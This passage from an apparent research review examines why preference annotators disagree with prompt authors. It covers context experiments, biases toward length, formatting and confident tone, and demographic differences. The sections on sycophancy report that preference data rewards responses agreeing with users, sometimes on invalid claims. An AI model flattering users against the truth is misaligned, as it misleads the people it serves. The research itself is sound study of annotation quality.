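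Participants' choices matched the existing labels in Anthropic's data only 56.1% of the time. The people who wrote the prompts also made those labels, so this is a rare comparison between outsiders and prompt authors on pairs of chatbot responses. The figure doesn't measure how often outsiders misread the prompts, because careless mistakes and differences in taste on either side would also lower agreement.

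### Why repetition can't reveal a different reading

Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Someone who always takes it to mean informative will give the same answer every time and look like an ideal annotator. Psychologists call this problem measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. If annotators have different values, a developer might train a model to adapt to each user, but if they have understood the question differently, the developer should reword the question.

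This example concerns the question that annotators answer, but the same is true of their readings of a prompt. Suppose annotators judge a pair twice and don't remember their first answer. Let p be the probability that a particular annotator picks response A. Averaged over annotators,

`rate of disagreement between annotators − rate of disagreement with oneself = 2 × variance of p`

If people disagree with themselves as often as with each other, they don't differ in any stable way on that pair. A larger gap means larger stable differences, but it doesn't reveal what those differences are. Here are three invented situations that produce the same share of labels for A:

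| Situation | Labels for A | Two annotators disagree | One annotator changes their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% read the prompt one way and 30% another, with 10% slips | 66% | 45% | 18% |
| All read it the same way, but tastes split 70 to 30, with 10% slips | 66% | 45% | 18% |
| All read it the same way and waver, each picking A 66% of the time | 66% | 45% | 45% |

Asking annotators the same question again identifies those who waver, but no number of repeats can show whether annotators disagree because they read the prompt differently or because they have different tastes.

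Researchers can use differential item functioning analysis, a method from psychological and educational testing. It matches people from two groups on their overall scores and checks whether they still answer a particular item differently. For example, two groups might usually give similar helpfulness ratings but differ by 20 points on responses to people in distress. That would suggest that one group counts emotional support as help and the other doesn't. A difference in values could produce the same result, though, so researchers would still have to ask people what they meant.

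The analysis also needs many ratings per item, while preference datasets often have three to five. The researcher has to know which groups to compare, which is hard if the people who picture a talking database have nothing else in common. The analysis therefore works better for finding a different sense of "helpful" that recurs across hundreds of items than for finding a different reading of a single prompt.

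Interviews are more direct, because the researcher can ask annotators what they thought the prompt's author wanted. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators, but they don't conduct interviews or run a differential item functioning analysis. They place both methods in the most expensive of their three packages, which adds at least 50% to the cost of annotation. The cheapest package has each annotator label 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. That would add about $250 to a $5,000 project, but it can't detect whether annotators read a prompt differently from one another.

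Written reasons are easier to collect at scale, and the annotators of HelpSteer3-Preference already supply them. But Wu's experiment shows that people can write a plausible reason for a choice they didn't make. An annotator who explains a choice by saying that the prompt's author wanted a command line may have thought of that only after choosing. Having annotators write down their reading of the prompt before they see the responses avoids this problem.

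### When more than one response is acceptable

An annotator may also recognise two readings of a prompt and accept a response to either. For example, a model could say that Malaysia became independent in 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or in 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that recording a single winner can hide the fact that other responses were acceptable. Annotators who would have accepted both dates may pick different ones if they have to choose, and so appear to disagree.

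Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge responses to 107 prompts about culture, language and local politics. Each prompt had three responses, and three people marked each response as acceptable or unacceptable and explained why. Participants could accept as many responses as they liked, and in 225 of 321 judgements (70%) they accepted more than one.

Chua and colleagues emphasise that for 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), a majority of participants accepted at least two responses. This adds little to the fact that participants accepted 65% of all responses, since random acceptance at that rate would produce a figure of about 80%. As evidence that participants were not accepting responses indiscriminately, the researchers report that those who accepted more responses were no less likely to agree with the majority. This is a weak test because there were only 20 participants.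 Each person's vote also counts towards the majority, so even random acceptances would agree with it about 88% of the time.

The individual judgements are more useful for thinking about preference pairs. Participants didn't have to choose a winner, but each set of three responses can be split into pairs. The participant judging them found both responses acceptable in 41% of these pairs and neither acceptable in 11%, so acceptability alone wouldn't have decided a forced choice in about half of them. Participants might still have had a clear favourite, since two acceptable responses needn't be equally good.

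Chua and colleagues picked each prompt's winner afterwards by counting acceptances. For 44 prompts (41%), two or more responses tied for first place, so an arbitrary rule decided the winner. The rule probably affected the overall result too. Response A won the most prompts (57 to B's 36), although participants accepted B slightly more often (220 times to 212).

The written explanations suggest that some of the accepted runners-up reflected another reading. For one prompt about a village proverb, the winning response gave practical advice. Another response interpreted the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult, and two of the three participants accepted it. But most prompts concerned contested values, and the researchers had asked the models for one response that agreed, one that disagreed and one that balanced both sides. They also told participants that there was no single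 correct answer. The 70% may therefore reflect tolerance for different opinions more than unclear prompts, and it could be much lower for ordinary requests.

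## Do judgements change when annotators are told what the user wanted?

Telling annotators what the user wanted can help separate different readings of a prompt from different tastes, which repeating the question can't do. If annotators disagreed because each had imagined a different user, they should agree more often once they are told. If they had all imagined the same wrong user, they already agreed, so a researcher would look for reversed labels instead. Most published tests use language models as judges, and only a few use people. In nearly all the tests, the researchers invented the user's wishes because they couldn't ask the people who wrote the prompts.

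### One pair, two assignments

In one pair from the experiments by Pitis and colleagues, the prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Response A covers vitamin C, fibre and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s. Response B covers sales, customer choice and supply chains. As printed, each is a single paragraph outlining what "this essay will" discuss, so a strict annotator might reject both.

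An annotator who has only the prompt has no good reason to prefer one response's topic over the other's, so they have to judge on something else, such as which response reads better. Suppose they learn that the prompt came from a student in a nutrition class who needs credible nutritional facts and some history. Response A is better for that student. If the prompt came from a student preparing for a business studies competition, response B is better, even though the prompt and the responses are the same.

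Pitis and colleagues did not collect a panel's votes on this pair, so the figures below are invented. They assume that nine annotators in ten choose the response that suits the assignment they have in mind:

| What annotators know | What they imagine | Share choosing A | Chance that two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt | Half imagine each assignment | 50% | 50% |
| Only the prompt | Everyone imagines the nutrition class | 90% | 82% |
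| It is for the nutrition class | The nutrition class | 90% | 82% |
| It is for the business competition | The business competition | 10% | 82% |

Telling a divided panel about either assignment raises agreement from 50% to 82%. But if all the annotators had assumed the nutrition class, telling them about the competition would reverse the label and leave agreement at 82%. A researcher who measured only agreement would then conclude that the information had made no difference.

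### Building preferences that reverse

The pineapple pair comes from the Reasonable Preference Reversal dataset, in which each pair of responses appears twice, once with a context that favours the first response and once with one that favours the second. GPT-4 Turbo wrote almost all of the dataset. Pitis and colleagues started with 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each prompt, the model chose two criteria that reasonable people might apply and wrote two good responses, each better on a different criterion. The criteria couldn't be direct opposites, such as concise and detailed.

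The model then wrote a scenario of at most 100 words for each criterion, describing someone who might send the prompt and would care about that criterion. It also checked its own output and discarded what failed, leaving about 11,000 prompts.

Without a context, no judge can do better than chance on this dataset, because each pair of responses has both labels. The models Pitis and colleagues tested scored about 50%. These are some of the scores with a context:

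| Judge | Given the criterion | Given the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 75% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 93% | 81% |
| A small reward model (Mistral RM) | 87% | 75% |
| The same reward model, trained on this kind of data | 99% | 96% |
| The researchers, on 100 items each | 97% | 95% |

The only human judges here are the researchers, who knew how the dataset worked but didn't see the labels. Their scores show that people can use a stated context to choose between responses, though crowd workers might do worse.

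The untrained models did better with a criterion than with a scenario. A judge given a scenario knows who the user is but still has to work out what that person would want. GPT-4 Turbo's score may also be too low, because the model rated each response separately and Pitis and colleagues broke ties at random.

Some scenarios nearly state the criterion, although they were not supposed to mention it explicitly. In the nutrition scenario, for example, the student wants "credible nutritional information and historical context", so someone who reads it barely needs to imagine the student.

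The dataset can't show how often context would reverse ordinary labels, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote every pair to be reversible. On Preference Bench, whose prompts are mostly unambiguous, adding context raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only from 85.4% to 86.0%.

### Inferring the context and judging within it

Pitis and colleagues' bound on a reward model's error is simplest when the user has one definite context. Write c for that context and g for the model's guess. The lead is A's score minus B's score. Then

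`error ≤ |true lead in c − predicted lead in c| + |predicted lead in c − predicted lead in g|`

Suppose A's true lead for the nutrition student is 2 points. The model would predict a lead of 1.5 for that student, but it guesses that the prompt is for the business competition and predicts a lead of −1.8. Its error is 3.8 points, of which 0.5 comes from judging (the first part of the bound) and 3.3 from the wrong guess (the second part).

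A more specific context makes it easier to judge the responses, but the context itself becomes harder to guess. Pitis and colleagues give the extreme case of a context that names the preferred response. Anyone could then choose correctly, but guessing the context would be as hard as guessing the preferred response. In the experiments in this section, annotators who receive very specific instructions may therefore agree more even if they had never disagreed about what the user wanted.

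Pitis and colleagues also tested invented contexts on real votes. They took 1,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type their own prompts and choose between two models' responses, so these are first-party labels. GPT-4 wrote a likely criterion for each prompt, either from the prompt and the two responses alone or after also seeing which response the user had chosen. Judges then tried to predict the vote:

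| Judge | No context | Context guessed without the vote | Context written with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72% | 77% | 86% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 78% | 79% | 89% |
| Mistral RM | 78% | 79% | 86% |
| Mistral RM, trained on the reversal data | 77% | 78% | 91% |

Context that GPT-4 guessed from the prompt helped only a little, while context it wrote after seeing the user's vote helped much more. This may be because users had wishes that GPT-4 couldn't infer from the prompt. But GPT-4 could also have described whatever was distinctive about the winning response, whether or not the user cared about it. If a user had clicked the wrong button, GPT-4 would still have produced a reason for the vote, much as Wu's participants justified choices they hadn't made. The last column is therefore closer to an upper limit on what context could add than to an estimate of how much users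 left unsaid.

Model judges can also fail to follow the intent they are given. When Pitis and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo that the user wanted examples of bad responses, it still chose the response the user had originally preferred in 39% of the Chatbot Arena pairs. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a smaller model, did so in 70%. Newer models may follow such instructions better, as both of these are now old.

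In a further test, GPT-4 Turbo relabelled the reversal data while playing five users with different tastes. Without a description of the user, the trained reward model matched 78% of the choices of a user who liked precise, direct answers, but only 31% of the choices of a user who liked stories and metaphors. With the descriptions, it matched 92% and 82%. A judge who knows nothing about the user can therefore favour one kind of user and choose against another most of the time.

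### What happened when people received context

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, ran a larger test with human judges. They took 3,580 queries from five datasets used to evaluate language models. Three models agreed that 1,881 of these (53%) needed more context. For each one, the researchers had models write follow-up questions with possible answers, then used GPT-4o to choose a consistent set of answers. For example, the context for "Is coffee good for you?" might include that the user has hypertension.

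Few of these queries had two distinct meanings. Malaviya and colleagues report that GPT-4o classified 76% of the original 3,580 as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information, but only 2% as ambiguous (a query could belong to several categories). The context given to judges was therefore mostly about the user's circumstances, such as their expertise, or how they wanted the answer, such as its length.

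The models wrote an average of about nine follow-up questions per query. In a check of 154 queries, most human annotators considered about 76% of the questions important and 90% of the sets of answers realistic. The answers therefore describe plausible users, but nobody knows whether those users resemble the people who wrote the queries.

The main experiment had three versions. Judges saw only the query and two responses, or they saw the same kind of responses along with the context, or the models also received the context before responding. Three people judged each example, with 100 examples for each pair of models in each version. Malaviya and colleagues measured the average share of judgements that matched the majority answer. Three people choosing at random between the first response, the second and a tie would score about 63%. These are the human results with ties included:

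| Models compared | No context | Context for judges only | Context for judges and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73% | 77% | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 74% | 75% | 76% |

Agreement was higher with context in all six comparisons, which suggests a real effect, but only the rise from 68% to 77% was statistically significant. In that version, the models had also used the context to write new responses, so the judges weren't comparing the same texts. When only the judges received context, the gains were about 2 to 5 points, and none was significant. Language models acting as judges gained 7 to 10 points in the same version, and all of those gains were significant.

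Even these modest gains among human judges may come partly from a checklist, rather than entirely from understanding the user better. Before choosing the better response, judges with context had to mark whether each response satisfied each of the user's stated wishes, while judges without context had no checklist. Filling one in could make people read more carefully and use the same criteria, so a fairer comparison would give the judges without context a general checklist.

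Agreement was 77% to 83% on examples where one response satisfied more of the stated wishes than the other. Malaviya and colleagues take this as a sign that the follow-up answers provide more objective criteria. That seems right, but these examples are also easier. The gains their table lists for human annotators over the no-context baseline are unreliable, because that baseline is identical to the one for the language model judges.

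Judges with context also mentioned surface features such as style 5 to 7 percentage points less often when they explained their choices. This fits the idea that people rely on style when they don't know what the user needs. The checklist could also explain the drop, since someone who has just checked nine requirements has plenty of other things to mention.

### Changed rankings and the default user

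Context sometimes changed which model won. Malaviya and colleagues found that GPT-4o won less often than Gemini 1.5 Flash when neither the models nor the judges had context, but much more often when both groups did. Language model judges shifted strongly towards GPT-4o. Human judgements changed less and included more ties, which the researchers attribute to both responses using the context well enough.

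This reversal is weak evidence that annotators had misread the queries. GPT-4o may have been better at adapting its responses to the context, so judges could have preferred its new responses without changing their idea of the user. Giving context only to the judges is a cleaner test, because the models then respond to the bare query whether or not the judges see the context.

Malaviya and colleagues also used that version to ask which users the models' default responses suit. They found signs that these responses suit users from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies better than others, although human and language model judges agreed only weakly to moderately on this. This finding about the models' responses doesn't show whether annotators imagine a Western user when a prompt doesn't describe one, because the judges received a description of the user.

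### A beginner and an expert judge the same code

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, studied "vibe-testing", the habit of trying out models on one's own tasks and seeing which feels better. They wrote four user profiles, including a beginner who wants "very clear and well-explained" code and an advanced developer who wants short answers with little guidance. Language models then compared responses to programming problems from each user's point of view. These are the shares of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won:

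| Opponent | Prompt | For the beginner | For the advanced developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Original | 3% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Rewritten for the user | 77% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | Original | 9% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | Rewritten for the user | 94% | 82% |

The original prompts did not depend on the user, so the judges presumably compared the same responses for both users. If so, changing the user reversed at least three-quarters of their verdicts. Itzhak and colleagues note that GPT-5.1 tended to write concise solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained things at length like a tutor. Zhang and colleagues would probably have classified many disagreements about such pairs under verbosity, but here the better length depends on who is asking.

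The profiles made the choice fairly easy, since one user asks for explanations and the other for few. The judges were also language models, although six graduate students gave similar verdicts in a small check. Each student compared 12 pairs of responses on behalf of the beginner or the advanced developer. On the original prompts, two students chose the same overall winner, or both called a tie, 94.4% of the time (kappa 0.80). The students matched the language model judges 89.5% of the time.

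The crowd workers in Shoaeinaeini and colleagues' study had to infer what a user was like from conversations, and they agreed only about half as often. But the two studies differ in many other ways. Itzhak and colleagues also made their comparisons easier by excluding long responses and those on which the language model judges didn't agree enough.

On the rewritten prompts, agreement between students fell to 40.0%, with a kappa of −0.17. The students saw the user's profile in both conditions, so they knew what the user wanted even when agreement was 94.4%. The conditions differed in their prompts and responses, which became longer and more specific when Itzhak and colleagues rewrote the prompts for each user. The drop therefore doesn't show that context makes disagreement worse.

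The sample is also tiny, since the published counts imply only 10 comparisons with rewritten prompts. Two students judged each of nine comparisons and all six judged the tenth, so the tenth supplied 15 of the 24 pairs of judgements. If the six students split three against three on it, 6 of those 15 pairs would agree, or 40%. One contested comparison could therefore explain much of the low figure.

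The students' own accounts suggest that the difficulty of the task explains the result, although differences in taste are also possible. They called the task "difficult" and "exhaustive", and several sometimes skimmed long responses. They also struggled to tell whether a response met technical requests they didn't fully understand, such as a particular kind of complexity analysis. Itzhak and colleagues call the result inconclusive and recommend larger samples, shorter responses and annotators who resemble the users more closely.

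Even on the original prompts, students who agreed on which response was better often disagreed about its specific qualities. They agreed 98% of the time about which response had the more suitable tone, but only 49% of the time about which was clearer and 43% about which was easier to take in. In many of these disagreements, one student called a tie. Knowing the user seems to have led the students to agree on the better response, but not on everything about it.

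### When the intent is clear but the answer isn't

The most recent human results also show that annotators who understand the user can still disagree about which replies are acceptable. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether AI systems apply a remembered user preference in the right situations. Two annotators judged 400 situations in 200 pairs. They agreed 99.25% of the time about whether the remembered preference applied, but chose exactly the same set of acceptable replies in only 62.0% of situations.

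Some of that gap comes from the stricter measure, because a disagreement about any one reply counts as a disagreement about the whole set. If there were four replies and the annotators agreed on each one 89% of the time, independently of the others, they would choose the same set about 63% of the time. The researchers had also revised 112 of the situations before this check, which may have made the preferences clearer than in ordinary conversations. Still, the annotators disagreed about replies even though they almost always agreed about whether the preference mattered.

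Agreement can also stay low even when context makes people more accurate. In *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026), four annotators judged whom a speaker was addressing in a virtual environment with several people. From the words alone, they were right 54.5% of the time, no better than chance. On other items that included a line of spatial information, they were right 71.6% of the time, but their agreement (kappa) was 0.101, compared with 0.134 without the line. The two sets of items were different, so the line may not explain the whole improvement.

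Fewer of these studies use context from real conversations. *Why They Link* (2026) asked crowd workers why people had included links in social media posts, then repeated the task with part of the surrounding thread, using the same five workers and five new ones. The researchers report that the thread made the labels more accurate. Including new workers helps rule out the possibility that the labels improved only because the original workers had done the task before.

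Parry and colleagues also found texts that the original assessors had marked as not relevant to a search query but that annotators judged perfectly relevant under another interpretation of it. The annotators had chosen those interpretations themselves. The researchers picked out these cases because they were unusual, so the cases show that a different intent can completely reverse a human label, but not how often it does.

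## Which consistent biases enter when annotators have to guess?

Annotators who can't tell what a prompt's author wanted can introduce interpretation bias by judging responses on visible features such as length or tone, by filling gaps in the prompt from their own lives, or by following guidelines that give them all the same wrong reading. Researchers have often measured what annotators favour, but rarely whether prompt authors favour the same things.

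### Judging by what is easy to see

In Kinney and colleagues' 2008 study, generalist search judges relied too much on matching keywords and disagreed more than experts about what the queries meant. The generalists often seemed to give up and rely on simple cues.

A small calculation shows why surface features matter more when the intent is unclear. Suppose an annotator chooses between two responses according to

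`log-odds of choosing A = A's lead in fit, as the annotator sees it + effect of other features`

A preference for lists can affect an annotator's choices more when the annotator has to guess the intent. In an invented example, response A suits the prompt's author better by 2 units, but response B has a neat list, which two annotators each value at 0.4 units. The first annotator knows the intent and picks A 83% of the time, compared with 88% if B had no list. The second thinks two intents are equally likely, one favouring A by 2 units and the other favouring B by 2, so the responses fit equally well on average. This annotator picks A 40% of the time, compared with 50% without the list. The list changes the second annotator's choices by 10 percentage points, twice as much as the first's.

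Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. Five language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers marked the errors they found, and the researchers checked 300 outputs themselves. These are the shares of outputs with factual errors, leaving out refusals:

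| Instruction to the model | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative outputs, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' rates are rough, because the published percentages imply only about 50 to 60 checked outputs per row, and Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased. They also combined the crowdworkers' marks by taking the most common answer, so an error that only one person noticed wasn't counted. This may explain why the crowdworkers' rates are so low, but not why they are lowest for the authoritative outputs.

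The tasks in this experiment were fairly clear, so the experiment shows how people judge facts rather than how they guess intent. The crowdworkers could look up facts, and were instructed to, but annotators have no similar way to check what a stranger wanted. Tone may therefore affect judgements of whether a response fits the user's intent at least as much as it affects judgements of fact.

An earlier part of the study suggests that misunderstanding a prompt could affect other judgements too. When crowdworkers saw outputs written for a different prompt, they correctly marked them as less relevant, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions, although neither depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a first impression of quality influenced the individual marks. If so, annotators who misread a prompt may also mark the response the prompt's author wanted as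 inaccurate, and detailed ratings wouldn't show that the misreading was the cause.

### When is a preference for a feature a bias?

If people who write prompts also prefer long or well-formatted responses, annotators who choose them are not biased. For any feature,

`bias = effect on annotators' choices − effect on prompt authors' choices`

Suppose, with invented numbers, that using a list raises a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points when prompt authors judge it and by 30 when outside annotators do. The annotators' bias is the 11-point difference, because the authors prefer lists too. A study that looks only at annotators would find the 30-point effect but couldn't tell how much of it is bias.

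Much of the available data comes from people who judged responses to their own messages, so it mostly shows the second term. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven datasets, leaving out prompts with objectively correct answers. Its method finds recurring differences between paired responses, has a language model describe them, and estimates how much each difference changes a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

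On Chatbot Arena, formatting such as headings, lists and bold text raised a response's win rate by 19 percentage points, roughly the difference between winning 40% and 60% of the time. The preference was even stronger in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, where prose lost 48 points when the other response used a list. People in both datasets started the conversations themselves, so the preference for lists probably doesn't come from guessing what a stranger wanted.

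These figures are correlations. A response with headings may also be better organised, and holding length constant doesn't remove that difference. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore ran an experiment in which a language model rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of responses.

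On average, people were slightly less likely to choose the response with more of the feature (a mean correlation of −0.12). They chose flattering versions about half the time. But they apparently chose lists about as often as the study's reward models, which did so in 89.5% of pairs.

People tend to favour longer responses in ordinary preference data but did not in this experiment, probably because the longer versions here mostly added words, while longer responses in ordinary data often add information. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem, which also suggests that people like additional content more than length itself.

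The experiment may understate how much such features affect routine annotation, because most of its participants had to justify their choices in detail and could judge at most three pairs per study. Someone who labels pairs all day may skim more. The flattery was also easy to spot, as in a sample rewrite of a response about exercise that calls the user's question "insightful".

Methods that treat every preference for length as a bias can therefore remove a useful signal, since some prompts do call for a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of reducing length bias made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. However, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's data, length, refusals, toxicity and similarity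 to the prompt each have a weak effect on their own.

Movva and colleagues predicted annotators' labels from the responses alone and then added the prompt. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score rose only from 0.717 to at most 0.726. The gain may be small because annotators pay little attention to what a prompt asks for, or because responses often reveal the prompt. For example, a response that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" already shows much of what the user asked for. The numerical representation of the texts may also have missed how well a response fits a request.

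### Agreeing with the user

Users may want a response that agrees with them even when they are wrong, so their preference isn't always the right standard. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 response pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the responses on 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices.

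Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response the crowdworkers chose, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favoured truthful responses. They had written the messages themselves, so they may have been rewarding agreement with their own views.

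In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two responses to a user who believed one of these misconceptions. One response explained the mistake, and the other agreed persuasively with the user. The crowdworkers were not the users themselves and had no internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

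These crowdworkers had no personal reason to want agreement, and the researchers expected this to make their judgements more reliable. So outsiders may sometimes give a better label than the prompt's author. The crowdworkers' mistakes probably came from believing a false argument rather than from misjudging what the user wanted. The argument was unusually persuasive because the researchers used a reward model to select the best of 4,096 generated candidates.

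Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. A language model graded how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one:

| Type of claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
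|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and on Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference is reasonable, since a response should agree with a user who is right.

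The 23.4% for invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena is more worrying, though it may be imprecise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report results for any group with more than 100 examples, and with only 100 the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. The figures also depend on the language model's grades, although these matched the majority of human graders on 92% of 299 test items. The two responses in a Chatbot Arena comparison usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may also have been better in other ways.

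Chatbot Arena voters choose responses to their own prompts, so an outsider predicting their votes on these claims would have to favour agreement more than truth. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena voters choose what they personally like, while Community Alignment encourages people to think more explicitly about values. If this explanation, which they didn't test, is right, then how developers describe the task affects how much annotators reward agreement.

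Personal advice raises a similar problem. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for advice, mostly from PRISM. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Someone who describes a painful break-up may want sympathy as well as advice. An annotator who rejects a sympathetic response as flattery could be misreading the request.

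Calling the original label an error can therefore be wrong. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) searched Anthropic's data for pairs where the label seemed to reward sycophancy. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, then judged the pairs without seeing the labels. They considered 55 of 100 flagged pairs mislabelled, compared with 33 of 100 random pairs. But the crowdworkers who chose the original labels had also written the messages, so some of the "errors" may be cases where the new judges didn't understand what the crowdworker wanted.

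### Filling gaps from one's own life

An annotator reading a question about etiquette may assume that the asker lives in the annotator's own country, and a specialist may assume that the asker knows technical terms. If annotators differ from users in these ways, even careful annotators can repeatedly make the same wrong assumption.

Community Alignment records who made each choice, which allowed Movva and colleagues to measure how much individual annotators differed. For each feature, they estimated an average effect and a standard deviation across annotators. Assuming that annotators' preferences follow a normal distribution, these figures also show how many people lean the opposite way from the average:

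| Feature of the response | Average effect | Standard deviation | Annotators leaning the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Emphasis on environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or philosophical critique | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |

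The effects are in log-odds per standard deviation of the feature. Most annotators leaned the same way even on these five features, which divided them the most. Movva and colleagues report a similar figure, with 18% of annotators preferring prose to lists.

That 18% matters if annotators apply their own taste to strangers' prompts. Suppose annotators and prompt authors come from the same population, and the two responses differ only in format. A randomly chosen annotator and author would then want different formats about 30% of the time (2 × 0.18 × 0.82). An annotator who always chose the list would be wrong for only 18% of authors. So annotators who like prose would serve strangers better by ignoring that taste, unless the prompt suggests its author shares it.

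Movva and colleagues also found that several preferences differed between groups of annotators:

| Characteristic of annotators | Examples of preferences that differed |
|---|---|
| Country | Templates for drafted text; traditional, cautious choices that respect authority |
| Politics | Cultural or spiritual reflections; environmental sustainability |
| Education | Prose or lists; practical suggestions or broader critique |
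| Age | Prose or lists |
| Gender | Prose or lists; well-being and relaxation |

The evidence that these differences exist is strong. The p-value for political differences over cultural and spiritual reflections was 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. But Movva and colleagues report only p-values for the groups, not the sizes of the differences, and even small differences can have tiny p-values in a large dataset.

Suppose two groups each supply 20,000 independent labels, and response A wins 51% of the time in one and 54% in the other. The p-value for the difference would be about 2 × 10⁻⁹. But A is still the best guess for an annotator in either group, so knowing the annotator's group wouldn't change any prediction. The difference could still affect a dataset's average if its annotators came mostly from one group.

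Knowing an individual's past choices helped only a little more. Movva and colleagues used up to 16 conversations from each annotator to estimate how strongly that person preferred prose or lists, the most divisive feature. This improved predictions of the annotator's other choices by at most 1.1%. They didn't test predictions based on group membership, which would probably help even less for this feature because people in the same group often disagree about format.

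Li and colleagues' study of social media posts also found that resembling the author helped people only slightly. Expertise may matter more for preference labels. In Jha's study, experts sometimes unanimously chose one response while crowdworkers unanimously chose the other, though differences in taste or care could also explain this.

Preferences can differ between datasets. An informal tone helped responses on Chatbot Arena, but PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other feature Movva and colleagues compared across datasets. PRISM encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where jokes may be less welcome. Its participants preferred neutral language, but they also disliked responses that avoided giving any opinion. The datasets had different people, prompts and responses, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the difference in preferences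 depends on participants' backgrounds.

An apparent political preference may also be a judgement about the prompt. Mentioning sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points in Community Alignment, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read examples and found that sustainability often had little to do with the request. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. The preferred response suggested a black tuxedo, while the rejected one recommended renting clothes or buying them second-hand.

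The annotators may care about the environment and still think this user wanted fashion advice. This explanation is more convincing because they had generally started these conversations themselves. But preferences about sustainability also varied with politics, so relevance doesn't fully explain them.

The analysis covers only English conversations, so it can't show whether people make different assumptions when they read a prompt in another language. It may also miss cultural differences that appear mainly outside English.

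### Guidelines that give everyone the same reading

Developers can also decide how annotators should read an unclear prompt. Suppose 60% of the people who send the PostgreSQL prompt want a command line and 40% want a character to talk to. Let p be the share of authors who want a command line, and q the share of annotators who think the author wants one. If everyone chooses the response that suits their reading,

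`agreement between two annotators = q² + (1 − q)²`

`agreement with the prompt's author = q·p + (1 − q)·(1 − p)`

With invented guidelines that 95% of annotators follow, the results would be:

| Guideline | Two annotators agree | An annotator agrees with the author |
|---|---|---|
| None; annotators split 60 to 40, as authors do | 52% | 52% |
| Assume the user wants a character | 90.5% | 41% |
| Assume the user wants a command line | 90.5% | 59% |

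Both guidelines raise agreement between annotators by the same amount, but one makes the labels less accurate and the other more accurate. The first formula doesn't include p, so a developer can't tell from annotator agreement which guideline is better. The same is true when annotators share an unwritten habit, such as always choosing the longer response.

The wrong guideline would still succeed by the standard Coyne calls extension if the designers had decided that the model should play a character regardless of what most users want. It is a bias only if the labels are supposed to show what users want.

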